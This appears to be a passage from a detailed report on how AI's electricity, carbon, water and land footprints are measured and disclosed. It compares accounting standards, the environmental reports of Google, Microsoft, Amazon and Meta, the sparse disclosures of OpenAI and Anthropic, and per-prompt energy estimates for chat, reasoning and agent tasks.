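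Both methods are acceptable under L.1801, a guideline for assessing AI systems. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, wrote it jointly with ETSI, a European standards body whose *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) have the same technical content. Under the guidelines, assessors should divide shared infrastructure according to usage, measured for example by energy or time.

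A company that counts only its AI chips will get a lower figure still. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* multiplies the chips' power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and other computing equipment, and then by the PUE. By that rule, the chips would account for only about 201 of the example's 420 gigawatt-hours. Operators also keep spare servers ready for sudden demand. The white paper would attribute this idle and reserved capacity to AI customers, but a company that measured only active machines would leave it out.

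Outsiders can rarely check any of this from published totals. Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025) points out that estimates for data centres as a whole will leave AI's share unclear until companies disclose it.

### Training and chips

Training is fairly easy to account for in a company's annual total, because the electricity counts in the year the company used it. It is harder to account for in figures for one model or one request. Google's 2025 paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, for instance, covers only inference, so its figures per request exclude training.

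To include training in the footprint of each request, a developer has to guess how much people will use the model before it is retired. If training takes 60 gigawatt-hours, the middle of the estimates for GPT-4, it adds 0.6 watt-hours to each request over 100 billion requests, but only 0.06 over a trillion. Aczel and colleagues assume that answering a ChatGPT prompt takes 0.42 watt-hours. In an example in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, training makes up between 32 and 56 per cent of a customer's footprint, depending on the model's assumed lifetime output. If the other emissions per answer stay the same, a less than threefold change in that output accounts for the whole range. According to the white paper, no developer of a leading model publishes a figure for lifetime output.

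Under L.1801, developers should divide the footprint of training a foundation model, one that can serve many purposes, according to its estimated volume of inference and the number of models that others derive from it. This is reasonable, but a developer who expects heavy use can report a smaller footprint per answer than one who expects little. The guideline limits this problem by requiring a separate figure for training. It also calls for keeping the initial training, which a developer can meter, separate from later retraining, which is estimated using assumptions.

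The company must similarly guess how long its chips will last. Emissions from making the chips fall under the buyer's Scope 3, in the GHG Protocol's "capital goods" category. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* spreads these emissions over four years, which gives 13 grams of CO2 for each hour of a chip's life. If the example data centre ran only AI, on chips that draw 700 watts each like Nvidia's H100 at full power, it would hold about 82,000 of them. Making them would add about 9,400 tonnes a year, or 6,200 if the company assumed six years of use.

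Emissions from making the chips add little to the 444,000 tonnes from electricity. On the Swiss grid, they would equal nearly a quarter of the electricity's emissions, and the estimate covers only the chips, not the rest of the server or the building. This explains how *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, can describe manufacturing as a substantial and sometimes dominant share of lifetime carbon. As a company's electricity gets cleaner, its published footprint depends more on figures that chip makers do not disclose.

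### Who reports a rented data centre

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets each company choose how to decide which operations count towards its emissions. Under the operational control approach, it counts the sites it runs. Under the financial control approach, it counts those whose financial and operating policies it directs for its own economic benefit. It can also count emissions in proportion to its share of ownership. The choice matters a lot to AI developers who rent, but makes little difference to a firm that owns and runs everything it uses.

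Suppose that a developer rents the whole example building on an operating lease, an ordinary rental that leaves ownership with the landlord. By the default rules of the GHG Protocol, the emissions from its electricity would appear as follows:

| | Owner uses operational control | Owner uses financial control |
|---|---|---|
| **Tenant uses operational control** | Tenant: Scope 2; owner: Scope 3 | Both: Scope 2 |
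| **Tenant uses financial control** | Both: Scope 3 | Tenant: Scope 3; owner: Scope 2 |

So 444,000 tonnes could appear in the Scope 2 totals of both companies, or of neither, without either breaking the rules. Companies may depart from the defaults for operational control if they disclose and justify the decision. Adding up the industry's emissions therefore requires knowing each company's method and lease terms, and leases are often confidential.

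Many developers buy computing as a service rather than renting a building. If they have no control over the data centre, its emissions belong in their Scope 3, and they depend on the operator for data. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* illustrates the difference this data can make with a customer that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. An estimate from the bill alone gives 13.4 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, while one using the provider's own figures for each unit of text gives 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes.

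The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of each data centre to report, whether the servers inside belong to the operator or to a customer. The regulation does not produce a total for a developer whose models run in several buildings with different owners, and its indicators do not separate AI from other work.

### What the standards settle

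The Greenhouse Gas Protocol gives companies common definitions and methods for measuring emissions, but it does not cover water or land. It also does not fit AI well, because a chip maker, a data-centre owner, a model developer and an app company may all help produce one answer. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* finds that the protocol's scopes offer limited guidance on dividing emissions among these companies.

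ITU's L.1801, *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), assesses an AI system instead of a company. It dates from February, four months before Guterres spoke. It uses life-cycle assessment, which follows a product from raw materials to disposal. Initial training and hardware manufacturing count as production, and inference counts as use. The assessor must state the unit of output the figure refers to, such as a given number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and test how much the result depends on the assumptions.

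The method requires an assessment only of climate impact, although it looks like the natural standard for Guterres's request, which concerned the impact of each company's "systems". ETSI recommends a broad approach and lists water and land use as possible additions, but warns that indirect water use is hard to measure because it depends on which power plants were running at the time. The method does not apply to whole organisations, and refers companies that want a corporate total to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol or a similar standard. A company could comply fully with both without publishing anything about water or land.

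The UN agency's guideline, L.1801, also conflicts with UN University's advice on electricity. Under L.1801, companies should use emissions figures that reflect their power contracts, or the local grid average if those are missing. The world average is a last resort because it is the least accurate. Aczel and colleagues want companies to publish figures based on both the local and world averages. A company with large renewable contracts could therefore report a much smaller footprint under L.1801 than under UN University's method.

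The guideline has also had little testing. The ITU's listed supporters include Nokia, Orange, ZTE and several Chinese state-owned companies, but none of the large American data-centre operators or AI developers. In a May presentation, *Measuring the environmental footprint of ICTs*, ITU adviser Úbeda (2026) asked early users to try the method and help improve it. Úbeda said that current approaches rely on estimates instead of real measurements, and that data on water, supply chains and electronic waste are missing. The ITU planned a companion standard, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, for November 2026 to add up AI's impact across cities, countries and the world, but lists it as still under study. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a voluntary text from COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey, cites L.1801, but its signatories still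 recognise a need to "progressively develop common methodologies".

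## What Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta disclose

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta build and run their own data centres. According to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*, they hold about two-thirds of the power capacity of the fifteen operators ranked by the financial firm Jefferies. All four have published environmental reports since Guterres spoke: Google on 30 June 2026, Amazon on 1 July, Microsoft on 9 July and Meta on 19 November. The reports cover periods that ended before his speech.

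The table gives company-wide figures, with the change from the previous year in brackets. Emissions are in millions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent and are market-based, meaning they take account of each company's electricity contracts. Figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages in the reports or in press accounts of them.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | Year to June 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
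| Electricity (terawatt-hours) | about 44 (+37%) | 37.0 (+24%) | no total | about 25 (+35%) |
| All emissions | +18% | 21.1 (+27%) | 80.9 (+16%) | 11.9 (+45%) |
| Scopes 1 and 2 | −2% | 2.9 (sevenfold) | about 19 (+7%) | under 0.1 |
| Scope 3 | supply chain +25% | 18.2 (+12%) | about 61 (+20%) | about 11.8 (+45%) |
| Direct water use (billion litres) | 41 (+34%) | 8.2 (+22%) | 9.4 withdrawn | about 3.0 (−4%) |

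None of the four separates AI from other computing in these totals. Meta's electricity total comes closest to a figure for data centres alone, because data centres used 98 per cent of its electricity in 2024, according to Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). Amazon's emissions include those from its delivery vans, warehouses and grocery shops.

### Amazon's missing electricity total

Google, Microsoft and Meta together used about 106 terawatt-hours of electricity, a little over a fifth of the IEA's estimate for all the world's data centres in 2025. The comparison is loose because the company totals include offices and Microsoft's year started six months before the others'. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) gives its electricity use to the megawatt-hour. Google's 2025 total is calculated from the 2024 figure of 32.2 terawatt-hours in *Not greenwashing, but still…*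 (Le Goff, 2025) and the 37 per cent rise in Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

Amazon publishes the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of its data centres, 1.14, but not how much electricity they or the rest of the company use. It says that emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34 per cent to about 4 million tonnes, or 5 per cent of its footprint. Nobody can work out kilowatt-hours from those emissions without knowing how Amazon's contracts reduced them. The missing electricity figure matters because Amazon also says it added more data-centre capacity in 2025 than any other company.

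### Carbon by scope

All four companies report their emissions in enough detail to show that most come from the supply chain. Scope 3 emissions make up 76 per cent of Amazon's market-based total, 86 per cent of Microsoft's and nearly all of Meta's. Construction and hardware account for much of the growth in emissions. Microsoft's emissions from capital goods, the category that covers servers and buildings, rose by 44 per cent in a year. Clancy (2026) reports in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* that Meta's rose by 58 per cent.

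The headline percentages are less comparable than they look. Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, and Clancy both put the increase in Microsoft's emissions at 25 per cent. That figure matches the accounts that use Microsoft's own criteria for freight, business travel and the use of its products, which lower the total to 20.3 million tonnes. Under the ordinary rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the total is 21.1 million tonnes and the increase is 27 per cent.

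Google's headline figure, an 18 per cent rise in emissions, probably also leaves out part of Scope 3. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* gives the two component changes in its title. They combine to an 18 per cent rise only if Google's supply chain emitted roughly 9 million tonnes in 2024, but Le Goff puts Google's Scope 3 emissions that year at 12 million.

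Electricity contracts make a much bigger difference. In 2024 Meta reported Scope 2 emissions of 1,358 tonnes after counting its contracts (the market-based figure) and 6 million tonnes using the average mix of each local grid (the location-based figure). Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 figure rose tenfold in its latest year, from 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes, while its location-based figure rose by 21 per cent, to 12 million. Most of the market-based increase therefore reflects a change in what Microsoft buys rather than dirtier electricity. According to ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals*, the company had paused its use of certain renewable energy certificates that do not help to build new plants.

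Outside accountants do limited reviews of some of the figures. Deloitte reviewed the main part of Microsoft's fact sheet for the latest year and found nothing that needed a material correction. It says such a review gives "substantially lower" assurance than a full examination. Ernst & Young did a similar review of selected Meta figures for 2024.

### Water at the data centre

Google consumed about 41 billion litres of water in 2025, five times as much as Microsoft, while using only about a fifth more electricity. Google says that cooling with water uses less energy than cooling with air, and so causes lower carbon emissions. Amazon published a total for the first time this year. Axios' *Amazon's AI expansion drives emissions to record high* (2026) reports that Amazon's data centres withdrew 2.48 billion gallons, or 9.4 billion litres. Amazon returned some of that water, so the figure is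 an upper limit on the data centres' consumption and should not be ranked with the other three companies' figures.

Companies can also revise their water totals years later. In Microsoft's 2025 report, its consumption appeared to fall from almost 8 billion litres in 2023 to almost 6 billion in 2024. Le Goff noticed that Microsoft had changed its estimation method between the two years and warned that the figures were not comparable. Microsoft has since applied the new method to earlier years and added volumes it had previously missed. The revised figures show consumption rising 15 per cent over the same period, from 5.8 to 6.7 billion litres.

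Meta's index contains an error in its water figures for 2021. It lists consumption of 162 million litres for data centres and 2,406 million for offices, although in every other year the data centres consumed more than 2 billion litres and the offices less than 150 million. The same two numbers appear a few lines lower as consumption in water-stressed areas and everywhere else, so someone probably copied them into the wrong rows. The error does not affect the recent figures.

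### Microsoft's 29 locations

Microsoft's latest fact sheet adds a table of electricity use and water withdrawals at 29 locations. *Microsoft Shares Data Center Campus Power and Water Usage* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a response to community concern.

Water withdrawals per kilowatt-hour vary widely among Microsoft's data centres. Those at Boydton, Virginia, used 3.1 terawatt-hours of electricity, the most of any location, and withdrew 362 million litres of water. Those in Phoenix, which is in a desert, used less than a third as much electricity but withdrew 981 million litres. That is about nine times as much water per kilowatt-hour as in Boydton and 75 times as much as in Dublin. Quincy, in Washington state, had the largest withdrawals, 1,292 million litres, but 74 per cent of that was below drinking quality. The table lists no water below drinking quality for Phoenix.

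Hollands Kroon, the Dutch municipality that includes Middenmeer, appears with 46 million litres, against about 84 million in the drought year of 2021.

Each "location" in the table is a metropolitan area or a cluster, so a town may still not learn the figures for a data centre on its edge. The table gives water withdrawals but not consumption, and Deloitte did not review it. It covers only data centres that Microsoft owns, which account for 43 per cent of the company's electricity, as S&P Global (2026) also calculates, and about 36 per cent of its water withdrawals. Offices make up some of the remainder, as does the growing amount of data-centre space that Microsoft leases.

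Meta's 2025 index lists electricity, emissions and water withdrawals for each of 18 owned sites, with figures going back to 2020 for the older ones. It groups leased data centres on a single line. They used 3.1 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 17 per cent of Meta's data-centre electricity. Amazon publishes power usage effectiveness (PUE) by region. Google has listed water use by data-centre location in earlier reports.

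### Water at the power station

Meta is the only one of the four to publish its indirect water use, the water consumed in generating its electricity. In 2024 this came to 72.2 billion litres, against 3 billion consumed directly at its data centres. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the footprint of computing at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, calculated a ratio of roughly 24 to 1. Harder reports that in 2025 Meta's direct consumption fell by 4 per cent while its indirect use rose by 37 per cent, so the ratio has probably widened to about 33 to 1.

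Meta's figure works out to 3.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is above the 1.3 implied by the IEA and below UN University's world average of about ten. UN University's rate for the United States, where most of Meta's data centres are, would be at most 5.6 litres.

Meta's ratio of indirect to direct water use is almost certainly not typical, although De Vries-Gao told Axios that nobody knows whether it is, because the other companies publish nothing comparable. The ratio is high partly because Meta's data centres consume so little water themselves. At the same 3.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, Microsoft's indirect use would be about 18 times its direct use, and Google's about four times.

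The ratio of 24 also does not account for Meta's renewable energy contracts. Meta calculates that the plants it has contracts with consumed 5.1 billion litres of water in 2024, and it counts the other 67 billion as "avoided". By that method, its indirect use is less than twice its direct use. Meta publishes both figures, so readers can judge how much credit the contracts deserve.

Some water experts doubt that technology companies should answer for the water used to generate their electricity. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation in California, told Axios that holding the companies accountable for it is "probably not totally fair". His hesitation is reasonable, because a utility usually chooses the power plant and its cooling system. But Gleick also called it a legitimate question and accepted that asking it would speed up a switch to renewable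 sources that need little water.

His concession matters more than his doubt, because the reasoning companies already apply to carbon also applies to water. They report the carbon emitted by power stations they do not run, since their demand for electricity helps cause it. Counting only direct water use can also mislead. Axios notes that companies are increasingly replacing cooling that uses a lot of water with systems that need more electricity. For example, a data centre that stops evaporating water might cut its WUE from 0.3 to zero but need an extra 0.1 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of computing. At Meta's rate, power stations would consume another 0.39 litres to supply that electricity. Total water use would rise, even though the company could report that its own use had fallen to zero.

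A company can publish an estimate without accepting blame for the whole amount. Gleick's objection is mainly to the blame.

### De Vries-Gao's ranking

In July 2026 de Vries-Gao reviewed the newest reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and Meta's report from the previous year. He compared which electricity and water figures each company published and ranked the four on transparency, not performance. He put Meta first, called second place a "toss-up" between Google and Microsoft, and put Amazon last.

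Meta ranks first largely because it publishes a figure for indirect water use, which it kept in its November report. De Vries-Gao called Microsoft's figures for individual locations "a significant improvement in transparency". Amazon came last because it publishes the fewest measures and no electricity total. As Axios reports it, the ranking is one researcher's judgement without a points system, and his stated reasons don't cover land or AI's share of the computing. The ranking still fits the evidence well. If anything, Microsoft's table should now put it slightly ahead of Google for anyone who lives near a data centre.

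The companies that disclose more are not necessarily more efficient. Amazon reports the best water efficiency of the four, and Google and Meta report the best energy efficiency. Google does not publish a company-wide figure for water usage effectiveness, but de Vries-Gao estimated from Google's data that it would rank last. The totals in the table are consistent with that estimate. Google consumed about 0.9 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity, Microsoft 0.2 and Meta 0.1. These ratios include offices and use all electricity instead of computing energy alone, but neither difference could plausibly explain the fourfold gap between Google and Microsoft.

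### Reasons for withholding figures

Google says it doesn't publish a company-wide WUE because a global average would mask its approach to water, which depends on the risk in each place. Microsoft's figures for Phoenix and Dublin support this reasoning, since an average of the two would describe neither. In a wet region, evaporating water to save electricity may be the better choice, yet it would make a company's overall WUE look worse. But this is a reason to publish local figures beside the average, as Meta does, not to withhold the average. Withholding it also hides very little, since Google publishes its total water and electricity use and anyone can divide one by the other.

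Competition is a more serious reason. Boris Gamazaychikov, who co-founded the research and advisory firm Sustainable AI Group, told Axios that companies are reluctant to share much because they compete with one another and have shareholders to consider. A rival could use a company's electricity figures to estimate its computing capacity and growth.

This does not explain why Amazon needs to keep secret what its three closest rivals publish. The figures are also old by the time they appear. Microsoft published its figures twelve months after the end of the year they covered. Amazon also discloses similar information when it suits the company. Its report says that it added more than 1.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the last quarter of 2025 alone, which would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year at full power. And because WUE is water divided by computing energy, dividing Amazon's new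 water total by its published WUE should give a rough estimate of the missing electricity figure, provided both cover the same buildings and the same kind of water.

The competitive argument for withholding data is stronger for AI's share of the electricity, which none of the four companies has published. Rivals could use that figure to learn how a company divides its computing between AI and everything else, which they can't easily work out from the totals.

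Companies could also cite security as a reason to withhold this data, since an attacker could use a list of sites ranked by electricity use to identify the most important ones. Meta and Microsoft publish such lists anyway. The risk may justify withholding a building's exact layout or the route of its power lines, but hardly a national or company-wide total.

Collecting the data also costs money. Jay Dietrich of the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data-centre operations, told Computer Weekly that it takes two to three years and the cooperation of many departments. The article, *How AI and the Trump administration are fuelling ‘quiet quitting’*, reports that the industry's collection of sustainability data has stalled or even declined. Dietrich was thinking mainly of smaller operators, for whom the burden is heavy. This burden does not justify Amazon's failure to disclose its electricity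 total, because Amazon says it matched 100 per cent of its electricity with renewable energy in 2025, which it could not know without calculating that total.

Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint and that she would love to see a single standard. A common standard would help with water reporting, where companies still mix withdrawals and consumption. Amazon doesn't need one to publish its electricity use, because electricity is already measured in a standard unit, the kilowatt-hour.

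Companies can publish more figures and still make them hard to find. Le Goff concluded from Google's and Microsoft's 2025 reports that the companies were practising "obfuscation-by-complexity" rather than greenwashing in the usual sense, with flattering numbers up front and awkward ones in appendices. The web page for Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) supports this conclusion. The six numbers it highlights include the clean energy Google contracted, the emissions it avoided and the share of its freshwater consumption that it replenished, but not its electricity use, emissions or water consumption.

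### How well the reports cover each footprint

All four companies publish their total carbon emissions each year, broken down by the three scopes, so outsiders can see which parts are growing. The main weaknesses are that the figures don't separate AI from other work and that the headline numbers depend heavily on electricity contracts.

All four companies now give some figure for the water they use directly, though Amazon's measures something different from the others'. Three of the four leave out the water consumed at power stations, which, judging by Meta's disclosures, is more than they use directly.

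The four companies hardly report their land use at all. The land table in Microsoft's fact sheet covers the 16,266 acres in the United States and Belize that the company has paid to protect, not the land its data centres occupy. In GreenTech Lead's *Meta Platforms Sustainability Report 2025*, Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president of data centres, says that at the end of 2024 the company managed over 4,000 acres as habitat, more than half the area of the campuses it owns. The campuses would then cover roughly 8,000 acres at most, or 32 square kilometres. UN University's method, which counts the land used to generate electricity, would give Meta about 284 square kilometres for the same year. Google and Amazon do not appear to publish figures for either their campuses or the land used to generate their electricity, although adding up campus areas from title deeds would cost almost nothing.

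## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other model developers disclose voluntarily

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far less about their footprints than the four large operators do. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026), published by Bloomberg in August, reported that neither company had released its greenhouse gas emissions, a net-zero pledge or a sustainability report. Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that pays for carbon removal, but outsiders could not compare the payments with Anthropic's total emissions. SpaceX, which develops AI models through its SpaceXAI business, had gone public earlier in the year. Its listing documents described water scarcity as a risk to the company but did not address emissions.

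OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to report some emissions because a California law was about to require it. Anthropic was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, to measure its company-wide footprint. OpenAI had a sustainability steering committee and was coordinating with its data-centre partners.

Young companies used to volunteer more. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, committed to carbon neutrality and 100 per cent renewable energy before it went public in 2019. Raimonde and Maxwell attribute the change largely to investors. Funds with environmental or social themes attracted about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, told them that a company has little incentive to discuss a risk if no rule requires it and no shareholder asks. SpaceX's silence did no visible harm to its share sale, which supports his view. Google,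 Microsoft, Amazon and Meta face the same investors and still publish, probably because they began when investors cared more and would now have to explain stopping.

### Rented computing and small direct figures

A developer that rents its computing can publish accurate figures for its own operations while revealing almost nothing about the emissions from its AI. For example, its offices might use 20 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, while its models use 10 terawatt-hours in data centres that other companies run. On the average American grid, the office electricity would produce about 7,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, which belongs in Scope 2, and the computing would produce about 3.5 million tonnes. Emissions from rented computing can count as Scope 3. If these did, a report on Scopes 1 and 2 would cover 0.2 per cent of the total.

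Raimonde and Maxwell think OpenAI and Anthropic could choose this treatment because they rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Those companies may count the same emissions, but in totals that aren't broken down by customer. Microsoft's 37 terawatt-hours include the electricity it used to serve OpenAI, which it doesn't list separately.

Anthropic told investors that it plans to shift towards dedicated data centres of its own, according to Worland's *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (2026). Some of the planned sites will have their own gas-fired power plants, Marcellus Drilling News reports in *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). If Anthropic owns these plants, its direct (Scope 1) emissions could jump even in a year when its total footprint stayed the same.

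### Anthropic's listing documents

Anthropic filed its listing documents on 26 October 2026 and went public on 19 November. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct. People who live beside a data centre plausibly belong to that group, but the duty does not require Anthropic to tell them how much water or power it uses.

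Anthropic's filing deals with energy mainly as a business risk, in a section called "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints". In *BRIEFING*, a critical review of the industry's climate record, Joshi (2026) notes that the risks Anthropic names include volatile fuel prices and competition with other buyers of gas. He also reads the filing as dismissing renewables on grounds of cost. Anthropic warns investors that the "physical effects of climate change may increase our operating costs over time", but gives them no figure for its own effect on the climate. Heatmap's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power* (2026) adds that the filing also lists a backlash over environmental and social policies and California's wildfires as risks.

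Joshi wrote in November, after the filing, that Anthropic had never disclosed energy, emissions or environmental data "of any kind". Joshi opposes the AI build-out, but less combative writers reached a similar view. Worland found that the company said little about the climate implications of its reliance on gas, and Yoder (2026), in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, contrasted its near-silence on climate with its emphasis on responsibility. The public learned of Anthropic's $3.4 billion order for gas-fired generators from the *Financial Times*.

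Anthropic has publicly promised to bring new power generation online to match the electricity needs of its own data centres, to cut their demand when the grid is under strain and to install water-efficient cooling in them. OpenAI has made a similar pledge to limit water use at Stargate, its data-centre programme. Residents near a data centre would need figures for that site to hold either company to its promise.

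Without company figures, outsiders have to estimate emissions. *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) matches Anthropic's known contracts with particular sites and power plants, and estimates that electricity for these sites could cause 17 to 38 million tonnes of emissions in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. Joshi cites analysis that puts emissions from Anthropic's upcoming projects at nearly 20 million tonnes a year. The paper's range is wide because outsiders don't know how much power the sites will draw on average, a figure Anthropic could easily disclose.

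The project also says that Anthropic's emissions could exceed the latest location-based Scope 2 emissions of Google, Microsoft and Meta combined. Those total about 33 million tonnes, so the claim holds only near the top of the range. The methods also differ. The project assumes that the plants that can raise their output, mostly gas and coal, will meet Anthropic's extra demand on the grid, whereas the three companies' figures use the average mix of each grid.

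### Three figures for one prompt

OpenAI's widely quoted figures come from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 millilitres) of water. The French developer Mistral AI published a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2 that July, and Google published measurements of its Gemini apps in August. In *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates, Bahi (2026) could find per-request figures from only these three companies as of October 2026.

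| | OpenAI | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Average" query | Median text prompt | 400-token answer |
| Electricity | 0.34 watt-hours | 0.24 watt-hours | Not published |
| Water | 0.32 millilitres | 0.26 millilitres | 45 millilitres |
| Carbon (CO2 equivalent) | Not published | 0.03 grams | 1.14 grams |
| What it covers | Not stated | Servers in operation, spare machines, cooling and other overhead | Life cycle, including hardware |

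Mistral's figure for water per answer is about 170 times Google's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Mistral's life-cycle figure includes water used away from the data centre, for instance in making hardware, while Google's includes only water consumed at its data centres. Dividing Google's water per prompt by its electricity per prompt gives about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the 0.9 that its company-wide totals imply for direct use. If power stations consumed another 3.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, as they do for Meta, a Google prompt would take 1.2 millilitres, more than four times the figure Google gives.

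The carbon figures also differ because Google counts its electricity contracts. Its 0.03 grams for 0.24 watt-hours works out to 125 grams per kilowatt-hour, far below the American average. At the average American grid's intensity, the same electricity would cause about 0.08 grams.

Even a figure for electricity alone depends on which equipment a company includes. Google measured 0.10 watt-hours for active AI chips only, and 0.24 with the rest of the servers, idle machines and the building's overhead included. Part of the difference arises because the lower figure also uses busier machines in Google's most efficient data centres. OpenAI has not said which equipment its figure covers.

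In Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?*, Sasha Luccioni, a specialist in AI's environmental impact, gave OpenAI's disclosure a D. She credited Altman with the first public number for ChatGPT, but objected that he gave no clear method, did not define an "average query" or name the model, and left out carbon emissions and total use.

Google reports a median, the prompt in the middle when all prompts are ranked by energy use. Altman gave an average without defining a query, and a few demanding requests can raise an average. If 90 prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and ten use 5, the median is 0.2 and the average is 0.68. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would leave out more than two-thirds of the electricity used. Google's figure is much better documented than Altman's, but it is not enough to calculate Gemini's total electricity use.

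Altman's number is still believable for a short text answer. Bahi adjusted published estimates to cover the servers and the building's overhead, and five estimates for ordinary chat systems fell between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. The five came from different groups, and three were modelled independently rather than reported by companies. The agreement is a little weaker than it looks, because Bahi had to leave OpenAI's figure unadjusted, since nobody knows what it includes.

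### From one prompt to a year

UN University took a per-prompt estimate of 0.42 watt-hours and multiplied it by an estimated 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day:

2.5 billion × 0.42 watt-hours × 365 days = 383 gigawatt-hours a year

At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query, the total is 310 gigawatt-hours, which Hugging Face compares to the annual electricity use of 30,000 American homes. That is modest for a service of ChatGPT's size. A person who asks a chatbot a few short questions a day accounts for very little electricity.

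The total is also only about 0.4 per cent of the 93 terawatt-hours that UN University estimates AI used worldwide in 2025. By its report's figures, inference accounts for at least 74 of those terawatt-hours, so ChatGPT's text answers would make up roughly 0.5 per cent of inference electricity. Unless one of the estimates is badly wrong, the rest must come from other companies' services, AI that ranks advertisements or recommends videos, and heavier kinds of request. No developer publishes a breakdown that would show whether this is so.

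A per-prompt figure also leaves out training. By UN University's estimates, training GPT-4 took the equivalent of 13 to 18 per cent of the 383 gigawatt-hours. The multiplication assumes that every prompt is a short text exchange, but people also use chatbots to make images and videos, solve long problems and carry out tasks.

### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before it answers. An agent carries out a task, such as fixing a fault in a program, by calling a model again and again and using other software in between. Bahi gives these central estimates:

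| Task | Electricity (watt-hours) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

An agent's task therefore takes about 440 times as much electricity as a short answer. If one in every hundred of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts started such a task, those 25 million tasks a day would use about 1,370 gigawatt-hours a year, more than three times as much as UN University calculated for all 2.5 billion prompts. The one per cent is invented, but the example shows how quickly an average from June 2025 could go out of date.

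The figures further down the table rest on less evidence. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study. That study also appears to be the source of the 33.8 watt-hours that *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses for a long GPT-5 prompt with a high reasoning setting, about a hundred times Altman's average. The agent figures come from two analysts who applied estimated energy rates to logs of their own work. Their results depend heavily on how much energy a model needs to reread text it has already processed and stored, which no provider discloses. One analyst used a range of 1 to 25 per cent of the energy for new text.

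Researchers who can run the models on their own machines get better figures, but these also vary widely. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models whose weights, or internal numbers, are available to download. Among those that scored above 80 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, the chips used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. The range resulted from the choice of model and hardware, so a single figure for "a reasoning answer" would obscure a thirtyfold difference between systems that perform about equally well.

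Most of the extra energy used for reasoning goes into producing more text. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), turning on extended thinking made models generate 21 to 75 per cent more tokens per problem but hardly changed the energy used per token. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites a much larger increase, in a model that wrote about 6,800 tokens compared with under 400 for its ordinary version.

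Agents can also waste energy while they wait. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports that a system running an agent's steps one after another used 63 times as much energy per token of output as a fully loaded server. The chips sat idle while other software worked, and the agent's text kept accumulating. A commercial provider can fill such gaps with other customers' requests, so the extra energy use is probably smaller in practice. Only the provider could say how much smaller, and Bahi found no published measurements from any provider for its leading closed agent or video systems.

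Efficiency gains lower the energy used per prompt, while heavier tasks raise it. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. A per-prompt figure needs a date as well as a definition, and ideally the number of requests of each kind, so that readers can tell which effect is larger.

### Environmental figures in model cards

Developers can publish a model's environmental footprint in its model card, a document released with the model that describes its purpose, training and known limits. Salesforce, a business-software company, has added environmental sections to the cards of some of its models, with estimates of energy and carbon for training and inference. The models it names, including First Name Match and Account Match, do narrow office tasks, so their footprints are a poor guide to a large chatbot's.

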